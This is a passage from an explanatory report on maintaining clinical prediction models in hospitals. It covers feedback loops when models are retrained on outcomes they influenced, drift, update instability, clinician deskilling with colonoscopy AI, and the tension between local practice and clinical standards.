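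If doctors respond more strongly, the predictions may never settle. With h(ρ) = 0.4 − ρ, doctors who see a score of 40% treat enough to remove the risk, so the retrained model predicts 0%. Doctors then give no treatment, the risk returns to 40%, and successive versions keep alternating between the two scores. Liley and colleagues prove that the predictions fail to converge if, at the score that retraining would leave unchanged, a one-point rise in the score lowers the observed risk by a point or more. The only exception is when the first score already equals that value.

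Even if predictions stabilize with repeated retraining, they may not serve patients well. Liley and colleagues give a counterexample in which acting on the stable score prevents fewer bad outcomes than the available resources allow. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can appear to perform worse after deployment, which could lead a hospital to reject a real improvement.

The assumption about data is the easiest to challenge, because developers can keep old records and include treatments in the training data. Liley and colleagues also accept simple retraining where nobody acts on the score. They cite EuroSCORE II, a heart surgery model that doctors can use to tell patients their risk without recommending for or against the operation.

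### Error amplification in intensive-care records

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop using 31,269 intensive-care records from Boston, where about 10% of the patients had died. They focused on the false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model wrongly predicts will die. When the model flagged a survivor and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the recorded outcome to death, as if the patient had received palliative care instead of treatment. They then updated the model with the altered records and tested it on unaltered ones.

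They set the initial false positive rate at 20%, but it kept rising as they updated a logistic regression model (a simple statistical model), while the AUC stayed stable. To see how this can happen, take a simplified example in which 100 of 1,000 patients would die and 900 would survive. The model wrongly flags 180 survivors, who are all recorded as deaths, leaving 720 recorded survivors. The developer then chooses a threshold that flags 20% of those 720, or 144. If the new model also flags patients like the original 180, its true false positive rate is 324 out of 900, or 36%. Two more updates raise it to 49% and then 59%, while the developer measures 20% every time. The model can still rank patients in the same order, so its AUC may not change.

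The problem does sometimes show up in AUC. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a lower AUC when it was updated every year than when it was trained only once, on data from 1996 and 1997. Without the feedback loop, yearly updating had clearly been better. A developer therefore can't judge an update policy from tests on clean historical data alone.

The false positive rate rose fastest under online updating that made one small adjustment using only the latest data. It rose least when every update used all the data collected so far, including the original training set. Refitting the model on only the previous year's records was among the worst methods, although earlier researchers had favored it because it adapts quickly to changes in record systems.

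Keeping old data dilutes the errors. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 clean records and adds 20,000 new ones, 18,000 of them from survivors. A false positive rate of 20% corrupts 3,600 of the new records. The corrupted records make up 12% of the combined data, but would make up 18% if the hospital discarded the old records.

The main results assume that clinicians accept every prediction, which Adam and colleagues describe as a worst case. The false positive rate rose more slowly when simulated clinicians accepted predictions only 50% to 90% of the time. The researchers also let trust fall as the model's false positive rate on the old, clean data increased. This helped with one type of model but not with random forests, whose changing thresholds made their false positive rate on that data look better.

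Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, named this process error amplification: a model gets worse because its own errors corrupt the labels used to update it. Their definition excludes correct predictions that avert an outcome, which they say need different remedies. They tested several choices that a developer can control:

- **Alert threshold.** The threshold with the best initial F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct, had a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a slightly lower F1 score had a rate of 9%, and the model performed better on average in later years.
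- **Model complexity.** With an initial false positive rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it could fit the corrupted labels more closely. At 10%, complexity made no clear difference.
- **Update frequency.** On a non-medical dataset about income, frequent updates did no extra harm when the researchers kept all the data. They did more harm when each update discarded the oldest records.

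Both sets of experiments assume that a wrong prediction of death can cause the death. This is plausible for decisions about palliative care or ECMO. The assumption fits most warning systems poorly, because their alerts lead staff to give more care, and a false alarm mainly wastes staff time. The experiments are good evidence about how the feedback loop works if it exists, but they don't show how many hospitals have one.

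### When treatment succeeds

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated what happens when clinicians act on a model's predictions and some of the treatment works. They used 130,000 intensive-care admissions to hospitals in New York and Boston, and varied how often clinicians followed the model and how effective the treatment was.

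After one retraining, the specificity of a model that predicts death fell by 9% to 39%, with sensitivity held at 90%. If these are percentage points, the model would falsely flag 9 to 39 more of every 100 survivors. A likely reason is that the retraining data included many very sick patients who survived because of treatment, so the model gives similar patients lower risk scores. To catch 90% of deaths, the hospital must then lower its threshold, which flags more patients who were never in danger.

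The problem also occurred when no model was retrained. When a mortality model was built after clinicians had started using a separate model for acute kidney injury, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When clinicians used the two together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital can therefore contaminate the training data for one product by installing another, and the developer of the second product may not know that the first exists.

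The wide ranges reflect the settings Vaid and colleagues chose. They acknowledge that hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model or how well the resulting treatment will work. They found no updating method that preserved performance in every setting.

### Evidence from a warning system in Toronto

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. According to *From compute to care*, the program runs every hour and uses patients' laboratory results and vital signs to sort them into risk groups. It pages the ward's doctors and charge nurse about high-risk patients.

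In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues studied whether the hospital could safely retrain its deployed model. For 100 consecutive alerts, they surveyed clinicians in real time and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians classed 36 alerts as expected, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Agreement was associated with further clinical action, so how much the alerts contaminate the retraining data probably depends on both whether clinicians believe them and how many they receive.

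The researchers then estimated how retraining would affect the model if an alert had a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of saving the patient. The 10% chance was closest to what they had observed. They concluded that contamination changed CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but that the effects added up over successive retrainings. For example, if each retraining lowered the AUC by 0.01, five retrainings would lower it from 0.80 to 0.75.

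The small effect makes sense because an alert is unlikely to prevent deterioration. These tests assumed that CHARTwatch flags 70% of the patients who would deteriorate. If alerts prevent deterioration in 10% of those patients, 7 of every 100 expected deteriorations are missing from the database. If alerts prevent it in half, 35 are missing. In the invented example, alerts prevented 40% of deteriorations among flagged patients, enough to push the recorded risk below the threshold. At CHARTwatch's rate of 10%, a 40% risk would appear as 36% and the alert would still fire.

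This is the best available evidence on retraining a deployed system, and it suggests that the larger losses simulated by Vaid and colleagues would not occur everywhere. But it covers only one hospital. The researchers simulated the effect of retraining, using some inputs from real care, and did not follow patients under a contaminated new version. The 10% estimate depends on judgments from surveys and charts, because nobody can directly observe whether an alert saved someone. AUC also does not measure calibration. The results are on a poster, and no full paper appears to have been published by October 2026.

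Evidence from other deployed systems is thinner. According to *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, 66% of studies of deployed sepsis models did not report how well the models performed in use. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines. The declines could mean that the models had deteriorated, that treatment had prevented the predicted sepsis, or both.

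### Repairing the records

Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when clinicians use a model. A useful log would contain the score, whether anyone saw it, and what they did next. In the invented example, the log would separate the 80 treated patients, whose risk was 20%, from the 20 untreated ones, whose risk was 40%. But a log can't remove ordinary confounding. If doctors tended to ignore alerts about patients who looked well, the untreated patients' rate would be below 40%.

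A better log would also record whether the prediction changed the clinician's mind. Adam and colleagues suggested in 2022 that hospitals record clinicians' opinions just before and just after they see a prediction. They consider this feasible only for a random fraction of patients because it interrupts work. These records would still not show what would have happened to the patient under the original plan.

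A developer can instead drop the contaminated outcomes. In the 2020 experiments of Adam and colleagues, removing every newly flagged patient came closest to an ideal method that removed only the corrupted labels. Removing only the flagged patients with the least confident predictions worked worse than removing patients with recorded deaths at random. Dropping flagged patients also improved the AUC when there was no feedback loop, so some of the apparent benefit may have had another cause. The 2022 experiments again favored dropping all flagged patients. More sophisticated methods for finding mislabeled records had trouble detecting these errors, and on a credit-risk dataset they did no better than chance.

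Dropping flagged patients leaves the update with little data on the people the alerts are for. Colacci and colleagues tried a narrower rule, removing only patients who had an alert but no recorded deterioration, and reported that it may reduce contamination. In the invented example, this rule would remove 76 of every 100 flagged patients and keep the 24 who deteriorated. A model trained only on the remaining new data would learn that such patients always deteriorate, although their untreated risk is 40%. It might still rank patients well, so developers using this rule should check calibration as well as AUC.

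### Modelling the risk without treatment

Developers can instead keep the outcomes and estimate what would have happened under a different treatment, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention. For the patient with lung failure, such a model would estimate survival both with and without ECMO, which is what the doctor needs to know. It uses the weighting and g-methods described in the previous section and depends on the same assumptions. Balcarcel and colleagues say the training data should ideally come from randomised trials. No recent patient of this kind at the hypothetical hospital has received ECMO, so the hospital's own records can't be used to estimate survival with it.

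Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that simply adding treatment to an ordinary prediction model as another variable can make matters worse. Because of confounding by indication, the model may learn to associate treatment with danger and raise the predicted risk for people whom treatment is protecting.

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction for measuring a deployed model's performance. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by the predicted event. Their formula is:

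PPV without the model's influence = observed PPV − CE / P(alert)

CE is the change that the model causes in the overall event rate, and is negative if the model prevents events. Suppose the invented alert fires for 10% of patients and lowers their event rate by 16 percentage points, so CE is −1.6 points. Dividing CE by 10% gives −16 points, and subtracting that from the alerted patients' event rate of 24% gives 40%, the correct untreated risk.

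The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If confounding makes the treatment appear to lower risk by 5 points instead of 20, the corrected figure is 28%, still below the alert threshold. In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, the corrected measures closely tracked the true ones, while the uncorrected PPV had a relative error of about 65% when the model raised the probability of treatment by 0.16. The method handles only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't fit a system such as CHARTwatch, which produces a new score every hour.

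Ansari and colleagues also assume that a model affects care only through its alerts. If so, the model doesn't change outcomes for patients without alerts, and a hospital could use those outcomes to check for missed cases. The assumption is questionable where staff are scarce, because a nurse who responds to one patient's alert has less time for the others. Liley and colleagues expect risk scores mostly to redistribute care.

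Another option is to keep the old model and add the new one to it. In a part of their preprint that was not peer reviewed, Liley and colleagues describe doctors responding to the first score and then to a second score for the remaining risk. The 24% would then correctly represent the risk that remains after the first alert. However, every update adds another round of intervention, and the total cost has no built-in limit.

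### Keeping some patients without the model

Liley and colleagues also propose a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score. Their outcomes show the risk without the model's influence. If the group is chosen at random, comparing it with the other patients also shows whether the model helps.

The ethical objection is that these patients lose any benefit the model brings. Ansari and colleagues consider this especially serious once clinicians rely on a tool and it has become the standard of care, because patients without it may be at risk or get less than their fair share of resources. The loss could be large. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites preliminary results from a randomised trial of CONCERN, a warning system based on nurses' records, in which mortality was 35.6% lower with the system.

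The argument for withholding the alert from some patients is that a bad update would harm many more. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year like those in the invented example and withholds the alert for 50 of them. Eight more of those 50 would deteriorate than if they had the alert. If a contaminated update silenced the alert for all 1,000 patients, an extra 160 would deteriorate.

However, 50 patients are too few to measure the risk well. If 20 of them deteriorate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 54%, so the true risk could still be below the 30% threshold. With 200 patients deteriorating at the same rate, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%, but the hold-out causes 32 extra deteriorations. The larger group would prevent more harm than it causes only if, without it, the hospital had more than a one in five chance of releasing the bad update and leaving it in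 place for a year. This comparison also weighs harm to some patients against benefit to others, and a patient in the hold-out group can reasonably object to that even if the hold-out prevents more harm than it causes.

Old records are a poor substitute for such a group because patient populations change over time. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* tested alerts for patients with acute kidney injury. Of the patients without alerts, 26.8% had one of the serious outcomes the trial counted, compared with 16.8% of similar patients in earlier records. The trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when patients seem to have been sicker. Comparing the patients who had alerts with those earlier records would have made even a useful alert look harmful.

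Clinicians may also apply what they learn from alerts to patients in the hold-out group, which would contaminate those outcomes too. The kidney trial tested for this and found no significant sign that the alerts' effect shrank as a hospital used them for longer (p = 0.51) or as a clinician saw more of them (p = 0.48). These results are reassuring but don't rule out a small amount of contamination.

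A hospital can reduce this spillover by randomising whole wards instead of individual patients. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials but note that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) propose trial designs whose results can also help assess later versions of a model, which could spare some patients from repeated trials. Their method has to account for how a model's effect depends on how much its users trust it.

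Sometimes a comparison group exists without anyone having to withhold the model from patients. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes an evaluation of CHARTwatch by Verma and colleagues that covered 13,649 admissions to general medicine and 8,470 to other medical wards that did not have the alerts. This design avoids randomising patients on the same ward, but the wards treat different illnesses, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

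A hold-out group is easiest to justify ethically when a hospital first installs a model, because nobody yet knows whether the model helps and a staged introduction leaves some wards without it anyway. If a trial later shows a reduction in deaths as large as the one reported for CONCERN, withholding the model becomes much harder to justify. But a model that prevents that many deaths also contaminates more of the outcomes, so the hospital would then have a greater need for data from patients treated without it.

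## Drift in patients, in practice, in clinicians and in the model

Contaminated outcomes can make a sound model seem to have got worse. Drift, a change over time in patients, practice, records or the model, can change how well the model performs. The causes of drift call for different responses, but they can look the same on a performance chart.

### One chart, four causes

The invented model from the first section flags 200 of every 1,000 inpatients, and 30 of those 200 deteriorate, so 15% of its alerts are correct. Suppose that a year later only about 8% are correct. Any of the changes in the table could explain the fall.

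| What changed | Patients who deteriorated | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 50 | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Half as many patients deteriorate | 25 | 190 | 15 | 7.9% |
| Blood results reach the model late | 50 | 185 | 15 | 8.1% |
| Doctors learn to act on alerts and prevent half of the deteriorations | 35 | 200 | 15 | 7.5% |
| An update doubles the false alarms | 50 | 370 | 30 | 8.1% |

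If fewer patients deteriorate but the model still ranks them by risk as well as before, its predicted risks are too high and recalibration can correct them. If the ranking has worsened too, perhaps because a new disease has different warning signs, the model needs retraining. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction between when to recalibrate and when to retrain.

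When blood results arrive late, more of the model's inputs are missing even though the patients haven't changed. The gaps often begin on the date of a software change. The hospital should repair the data feed. Retraining on the faulty records would fit the model to the fault, and its predictions would be wrong again once the feed was fixed. A change in treatment can alter the relationship between patients' readings and their outcomes even when the records are complete, and the model should then be retrained.

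Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) recommend in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that a hospital team watch for planned software updates and new guidelines so it can adjust the affected models in advance. They say hospitals have long relied instead on users' complaints, which may come only after patients have been at risk.

In the row where doctors act on alerts, the model still flags the same patients. Patients without alerts deteriorate as often as before (20 of 800), while those with alerts deteriorate half as often. Nothing needs fixing, and retraining on these outcomes could start the feedback loop described in the previous section. Clinicians can also come to rely on a system and do worse without it. The hospital can detect this only by measuring their unassisted work, and the remedy is to retrain the clinicians.

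A faulty update is the easiest cause to identify, because the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same records, and any difference in output must come from the update. If the new version is worse, the hospital can roll back to the old one. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) recommends having a rollback plan for every update and investigating the cause before any retraining.

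### What happens to a model left alone

Calibration drift is a growing gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) describes seven models built from admissions to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested on admissions from the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients well but overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the machine learning models, and it was strongly linked to changes in how often kidney injury occurred. The researchers recommend updating models when performance drops quickly, not only once or twice a year.

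Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. One measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, about 73% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% would have the outcome, as would about 11% of those with a predicted risk of 5%.

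| System | AUC before release | AUC in first six months | AUC later | Slope before release | Slope in first six months | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

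The AUC of systems A and B barely changed in the first six months, although their predicted risks were already unreliable. System D's calibration declined the least and its AUC declined the most, so a hospital needs to track both.

Worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in patients' demographics. In system A, the association was about eight times as strong for missing inputs as for demographics. Many of the missing inputs in systems A and B were recent vital signs and laboratory results that were still pending. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, but a sepsis diagnosis took 3 to 14 days to reach the records and a confirmed outpatient diagnosis took 2 to 8 weeks.

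The study has a single author, covers one organisation and cannot establish what caused the drift. Systems A and B, which prompted staff to act, lost the most calibration. This could have happened if staff successfully treated the patients the systems flagged, changing the outcomes against which calibration was measured. Kopanitsa acknowledges that outcomes may reflect such treatment. However, calibration was only weakly associated with how staff responded to alerts, which gives some reason to doubt that this was the main cause.

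Drift does not always do much harm. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on records from three or four later years. AUC did not change significantly for any of the six models, though calibration shifted in some of the sepsis and delirium models. At one hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was no more common. The researchers suggest that a likely reason was longer patient records containing more observations.

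They used decision curve analysis, which weighs the cases a model catches against its false alarms, and concluded that the models had not become less useful. At that hospital's sepsis threshold of about 2.7%, the method counts one caught case as worth about 36 false alarms, so an extra 53 false alarms per 1,000 patients would count the same as missing about 1.5 cases. The nurses who respond to those alarms might weigh them differently. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare and were testing their own models on old records, so the study is modest evidence that a model can safely go years without an update.

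Yousef and colleagues cite a broader study by Vela and colleagues, in which model performance declined over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs. The pairs came from several fields, so the figure is not an estimate for clinical AI.

### How quickly old records lose their value

In 2017, researchers reported an early estimate of how quickly records of doctors' orders become outdated. They trained a program to predict the tests and treatments that doctors at a teaching hospital would order for newly admitted patients in 2013. One month of data from 2012 gave better predictions (AUC 0.91) than all twelve months of 2009 (AUC 0.88). Using every year from 2009 to 2012 was no better than using only the latest data, unless the program gave older records less weight. The best results came from halving a record's weight about every four months, so a year-old record counted about one-eighth as much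 as a new one.

The program was learning what doctors would order, which may differ from what they should order. The four-month figure therefore reflects how fast doctors' ordering habits changed at one hospital. The relationship between blood pressure and death may change much more slowly.

Discarding old records also has drawbacks. In the simulations by Adam and colleagues in the previous section, old records diluted the errors that a model had introduced into its own training data. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that a model refitted only on new data may overfit, learning the quirks of a small sample. Giving old records less weight is a reasonable compromise, but how much less depends on the task.

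### Updates that change individual predictions

A model update can change many patients' results without changing average performance. If a new version corrects 50 of the old version's errors and makes 50 new ones, accuracy stays the same but 100 patients get a different result.

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied this in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, using data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, most of them children. Their models predicted high-risk weeks, defined as weeks with more than three episodes in which blood glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours. They split each of four datasets into six batches by date and simulated a series of updates under four strategies: never retraining, retraining on the latest batch only, on a random sample of past data, or on all past data.

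The fairness measure was the difference in sensitivity between groups. A gap of 0.21 means that the share of high-risk weeks the model detected was 21 percentage points higher in one group than in the other.

| Strategy | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by caregiver's education | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
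| Random sample of past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on only the latest batch consistently widens the gaps between groups, but their averages only partly support this. Compared with using all past data, the gaps were wider for age, education and income but narrower for sex. Never retraining produced the widest gaps by sex and education.

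From one version to the next, between 0% and 7% of predictions switched between high and low risk. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, and for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones. There were fewer than 500 participants, so a few children may account for these differences.

Models that performed about equally well often gave different predictions for the same child. Under full retraining, pairs of such models differed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions, so a child's result could depend on an arbitrary choice between them. The researchers also retrained models on resampled data to see how consistent each child's predictions were. The paper's text reports low consistency for an average of 31.9% of individuals, but its table gives 9% to 17% across the groups, so the extent of the problem is unclear.

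The researchers also tried withholding predictions for children unlike those in the training data. This reduced instability among the remaining predictions, but the model frequently withheld predictions for 8.4% of children from lower-income families, compared with 5.3% from higher-income families.

A flipped prediction may be a correction, so a low flip rate is not enough on its own. The models were weak, with AUCs of 0.65 at best, and a stronger model's predictions might flip less often between versions. The study still gives a good reason to compare old and new versions patient by patient before an update. If the new version moves a child from high risk to low risk while her data stay the same, her doctor could wrongly conclude that her diabetes is under better control.

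### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on new data can overwrite what a model learned from old data. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its error is (w − 2)² on the old patients and (w − 5)² on the new ones. Training on the old patients sets w to 2. Further training on only the new patients moves it to 5, which raises the error on the old patients from 0 to 9. Training does not prevent this, because it now measures error only on the new patients. Training on equal numbers of old and new patients would set w to 3.5, with an error of 2.25 on each group. Real models have many more weights and can often fit both groups better than this if the training data include both.

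The chest X-ray experiment by Wu and colleagues, described in the first section, is a medical example. Further training on Boston images made the NIH model worse at the NIH, but staff who monitored only the Boston results would have seen an improvement. The same could happen within one hospital if developers trained a model further on data from a year in which some disease was rare.

Developers can detect forgetting by keeping a fixed set of older cases and testing every new version of the model on them. If performance on those cases falls, they can roll back the update and retrain on old and new data together. They also have to check that the old cases still reflect good care, because a model should stop following a treatment pattern that doctors have rightly abandoned.

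The latest-batch strategy in the diabetes study has a similar effect without any forgetting, because each new version is trained from scratch without data from earlier patients.

### Clinicians who get out of practice

Clinicians may also lose skills that they use less because of AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. For colonoscopies performed without AI, they measured the adenoma detection rate, the share in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

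The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

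The main objection is that the study compared two periods and had no control group of centres without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal variation, a change in the mix of patients or an existing trend could explain the result. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that, after AI was introduced, the colonoscopies that used it were chosen at random. This makes it unlikely that doctors reserved AI for particular patients, but it does not make the patients comparable with those seen before AI was introduced.

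It is also unclear whether the doctors found fewer adenomas because they had lost skill. All 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months seems a short time to lose an ability built up over so many. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to having the AI point out polyps. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall, which they saw at several centres and among most of the doctors, "points to a genuine change in behavior". "Change in behavior" fits the evidence better than "deskilling" does.

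The results may not apply to beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, but it studied only six doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design, a prospective trial of doctors with different levels of experience.

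If clinicians become less able or less willing to check AI advice, their overrides become less useful for training. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Attentive clinicians override 70 of the wrong recommendations and 45 of the right ones, so 61% of their overrides are correct. Later they override only 40 of the wrong ones and still override 45 of the right ones, so only 47% of their overrides are correct. They now accept 60 wrong recommendations instead of 30, but the override rate has fallen from 11.5% to 8.5%, which a developer could mistake for an improvement in the system.

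Capability weights might not correct this. Singh and colleagues base the first ratings on credentials and experience, which would place the 19 Polish doctors near the top both before and after the fall. Later ratings depend on agreement with the reward model, so a clinician who stopped noticing errors that the model shares would get a higher rating.

Regular sessions without AI would let a hospital measure clinicians' skill directly and give them practice. They would also produce judgments that the AI had not influenced at the time, which developers could use to check the labels from assisted work. Patients in those sessions would lose whatever benefit the AI provides, so hospitals could use recorded cases for some of the practice.

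## Local practice and clinical standards

Skilled and attentive clinicians can share a bad habit. If everyone on a ward gives too little pain relief, their overrides will be consistent, and a system fitted to that ward will learn to recommend too little. A clinical standard is the care that current evidence, guidelines and professional judgment support for a patient, which can differ from what a site usually does. Fitting a system to a hospital can move the system's advice closer to that standard or further from it.

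Variation between hospitals is justified when well-informed clinicians elsewhere would make the same choices under the same circumstances. For example, one hospital may have older patients, lack a scanner or stock a different drug of the same class, or its patients may have different preferences. Variation is unjustified when hospitals provide different care without any such difference in circumstances.

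### Two hospitals with the same override log

In an invented example, clinicians at each of two hospitals override 270 of 300 recommendations for one kind of patient. Experienced clinicians override them as often as new clinicians do.

At Hospital A, the system recommends immediate angioplasty for patients having heart attacks. In this procedure, a doctor opens the blocked artery with a catheter. The hospital has no catheter laboratory, so staff stabilise the patients and transfer them. At Hospital B, staff give patients of one ethnic group lower doses of painkillers for severe fracture pain than they give other patients with the same injuries.

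A program that learns from overrides would lower the score of the recommended treatment at both hospitals. At Hospital A, this would save time because the program would suggest a transfer immediately. At Hospital B, the program would start officially recommending what the staff do out of habit.

Sorting overrides by type, as Singh and colleagues propose, would probably help at Hospital A, where the software could recognise a local rule and add it to the site's description. At Hospital B, highly rated clinicians agree on a lower dose of the same drug. Their overrides look like judgment overrides under the framework, and the reward model gives those full weight.

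Telling the hospitals apart takes information that an override log doesn't contain.

| Question | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider check the reason? | Yes, there is no laboratory | No, staff have given no reason that explains the difference |
| What do other hospitals do? | Those without a laboratory also transfer patients | They give the full dose |
| Does the alternative serve the same goal? | Yes, another hospital opens the artery | No, patients stay in pain |
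| What would end the difference? | Opening a laboratory | A change in how staff treat these patients |

Even at Hospital A, the system should learn only that the hospital can't perform angioplasty. If it learns that these patients don't need angioplasty, its advice will be wrong when a catheterization laboratory opens, and the hospital won't be able to use its records to count the patients who would benefit from one. The doctors are right to transfer patients, but that doesn't settle whether the town should have a laboratory.

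### The argument for fitting a system to its hospital

The case for local fitting has three premises and a conclusion:

- hospitals differ in their patients, equipment, drugs and patients' wishes;
- advice that ignores these differences is worse for patients;
- records of local care reveal the differences;
- so training on those records improves the advice.

Hospitals differ, and there is good evidence that ignoring the differences makes predictions worse. For example, one chest X-ray model did much worse in Boston than at the NIH.

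The premise about records is the weak one, because records show what clinicians did, which reflects both local circumstances and local mistakes. How much this matters depends on what the developer fits. A recommender trained on local prescriptions learns how to treat patients from them, mistakes included, whereas adjusting a risk score to the local frequency of sepsis doesn't teach the system how to treat it.

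Fitting a model's predictions to a particular hospital can also conceal poor care. Suppose 15% of pneumonia patients die at a hospital where good care would reduce this to 10%. A mortality model calibrated to that hospital predicts 15%, so a manager who compares actual deaths with predicted deaths finds nothing wrong.

The argument therefore supports fitting risk estimates and known constraints more than fitting treatment preferences. Hospital staff can enter many constraints by hand, such as which drugs the pharmacy stocks and how long a transfer takes. An explicit list is easier to check than a learned preference, and staff can delete entries that no longer apply. Patients' wishes need different handling because they belong to individuals. Even if most patients at a hospital decline dialysis, clinicians should still offer it to the next patient.

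### When the guideline needs correcting

Guidelines are an imperfect standard. *Decision Support from Local Data* (2014) argues that decision support based on them is often out of date and can't help with complex care that no guideline covers. It proposes supplementing this support with menus of orders learned from local clinicians' past behaviour.

Many recommendations also have little evidence behind them. By one estimate, only about 11% rest on high-quality evidence. *A systematic review and quality appraisal of guidelines and recommendations* examined 109 recommendations on tube feeding at home and found that six had the top grade and 72 were "good practice points". The guidelines scored only 21% for how well they took account of values and preferences. *Methodological Quality of Pulmonary Arterial Hypertension Treatment Evidence-Based Guidelines* found a similar weakness, with a median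 score of 31 out of 100 for values and preferences, compared with 75 for clinical applicability.

Guidelines written for one disease can conflict in a patient who has several. Someone with heart failure, kidney disease and frequent falls may qualify under the heart failure guideline for a drug that makes the other two problems worse. An experienced doctor who doesn't prescribe the drug may be giving better care than the guideline describes.

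Sometimes clinicians who depart from the standard turn out to be right about patients in general. Doctors long avoided beta-blockers in heart failure because the drugs weaken the heart's contractions. In the 1970s, a group in Gothenburg began giving them to patients. Large trials in the 1990s showed that they reduce deaths, and guidelines now recommend them.

This history is a good reason not to treat every departure from a guideline as an error, but it gives less support to learning from overrides. A system trained on cardiologists' choices in 1980 would have learned to avoid beta-blockers, because nearly all cardiologists avoided them, and giving the experts more weight would not have changed that. Trials settled whether to use the drugs. An adaptive system could help by finding groups of clinicians who depart from a guideline and whose patients do well, so that researchers can test what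 those clinicians do.

### Learning from doctors' orders at Stanford

*OrderRex* (Chen, Podchiyska and Altman, 2015) describes a program that recommends hospital orders the way online shops recommend products. The program learned from a year of Stanford records covering more than 18,000 patients. If doctors who ordered a certain test also tended to order a certain drug, the program could suggest the drug after the test.

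*ClinicNet* (Wang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) used a neural network and records of 57,624 patients for the same task. It compared the network with order sets, the fixed lists that hospital committees write for situations such as a pneumonia admission. When both methods included just under half of the orders that doctors went on to place, 32% of the network's suggestions and 15% of the order-set items matched a real order.

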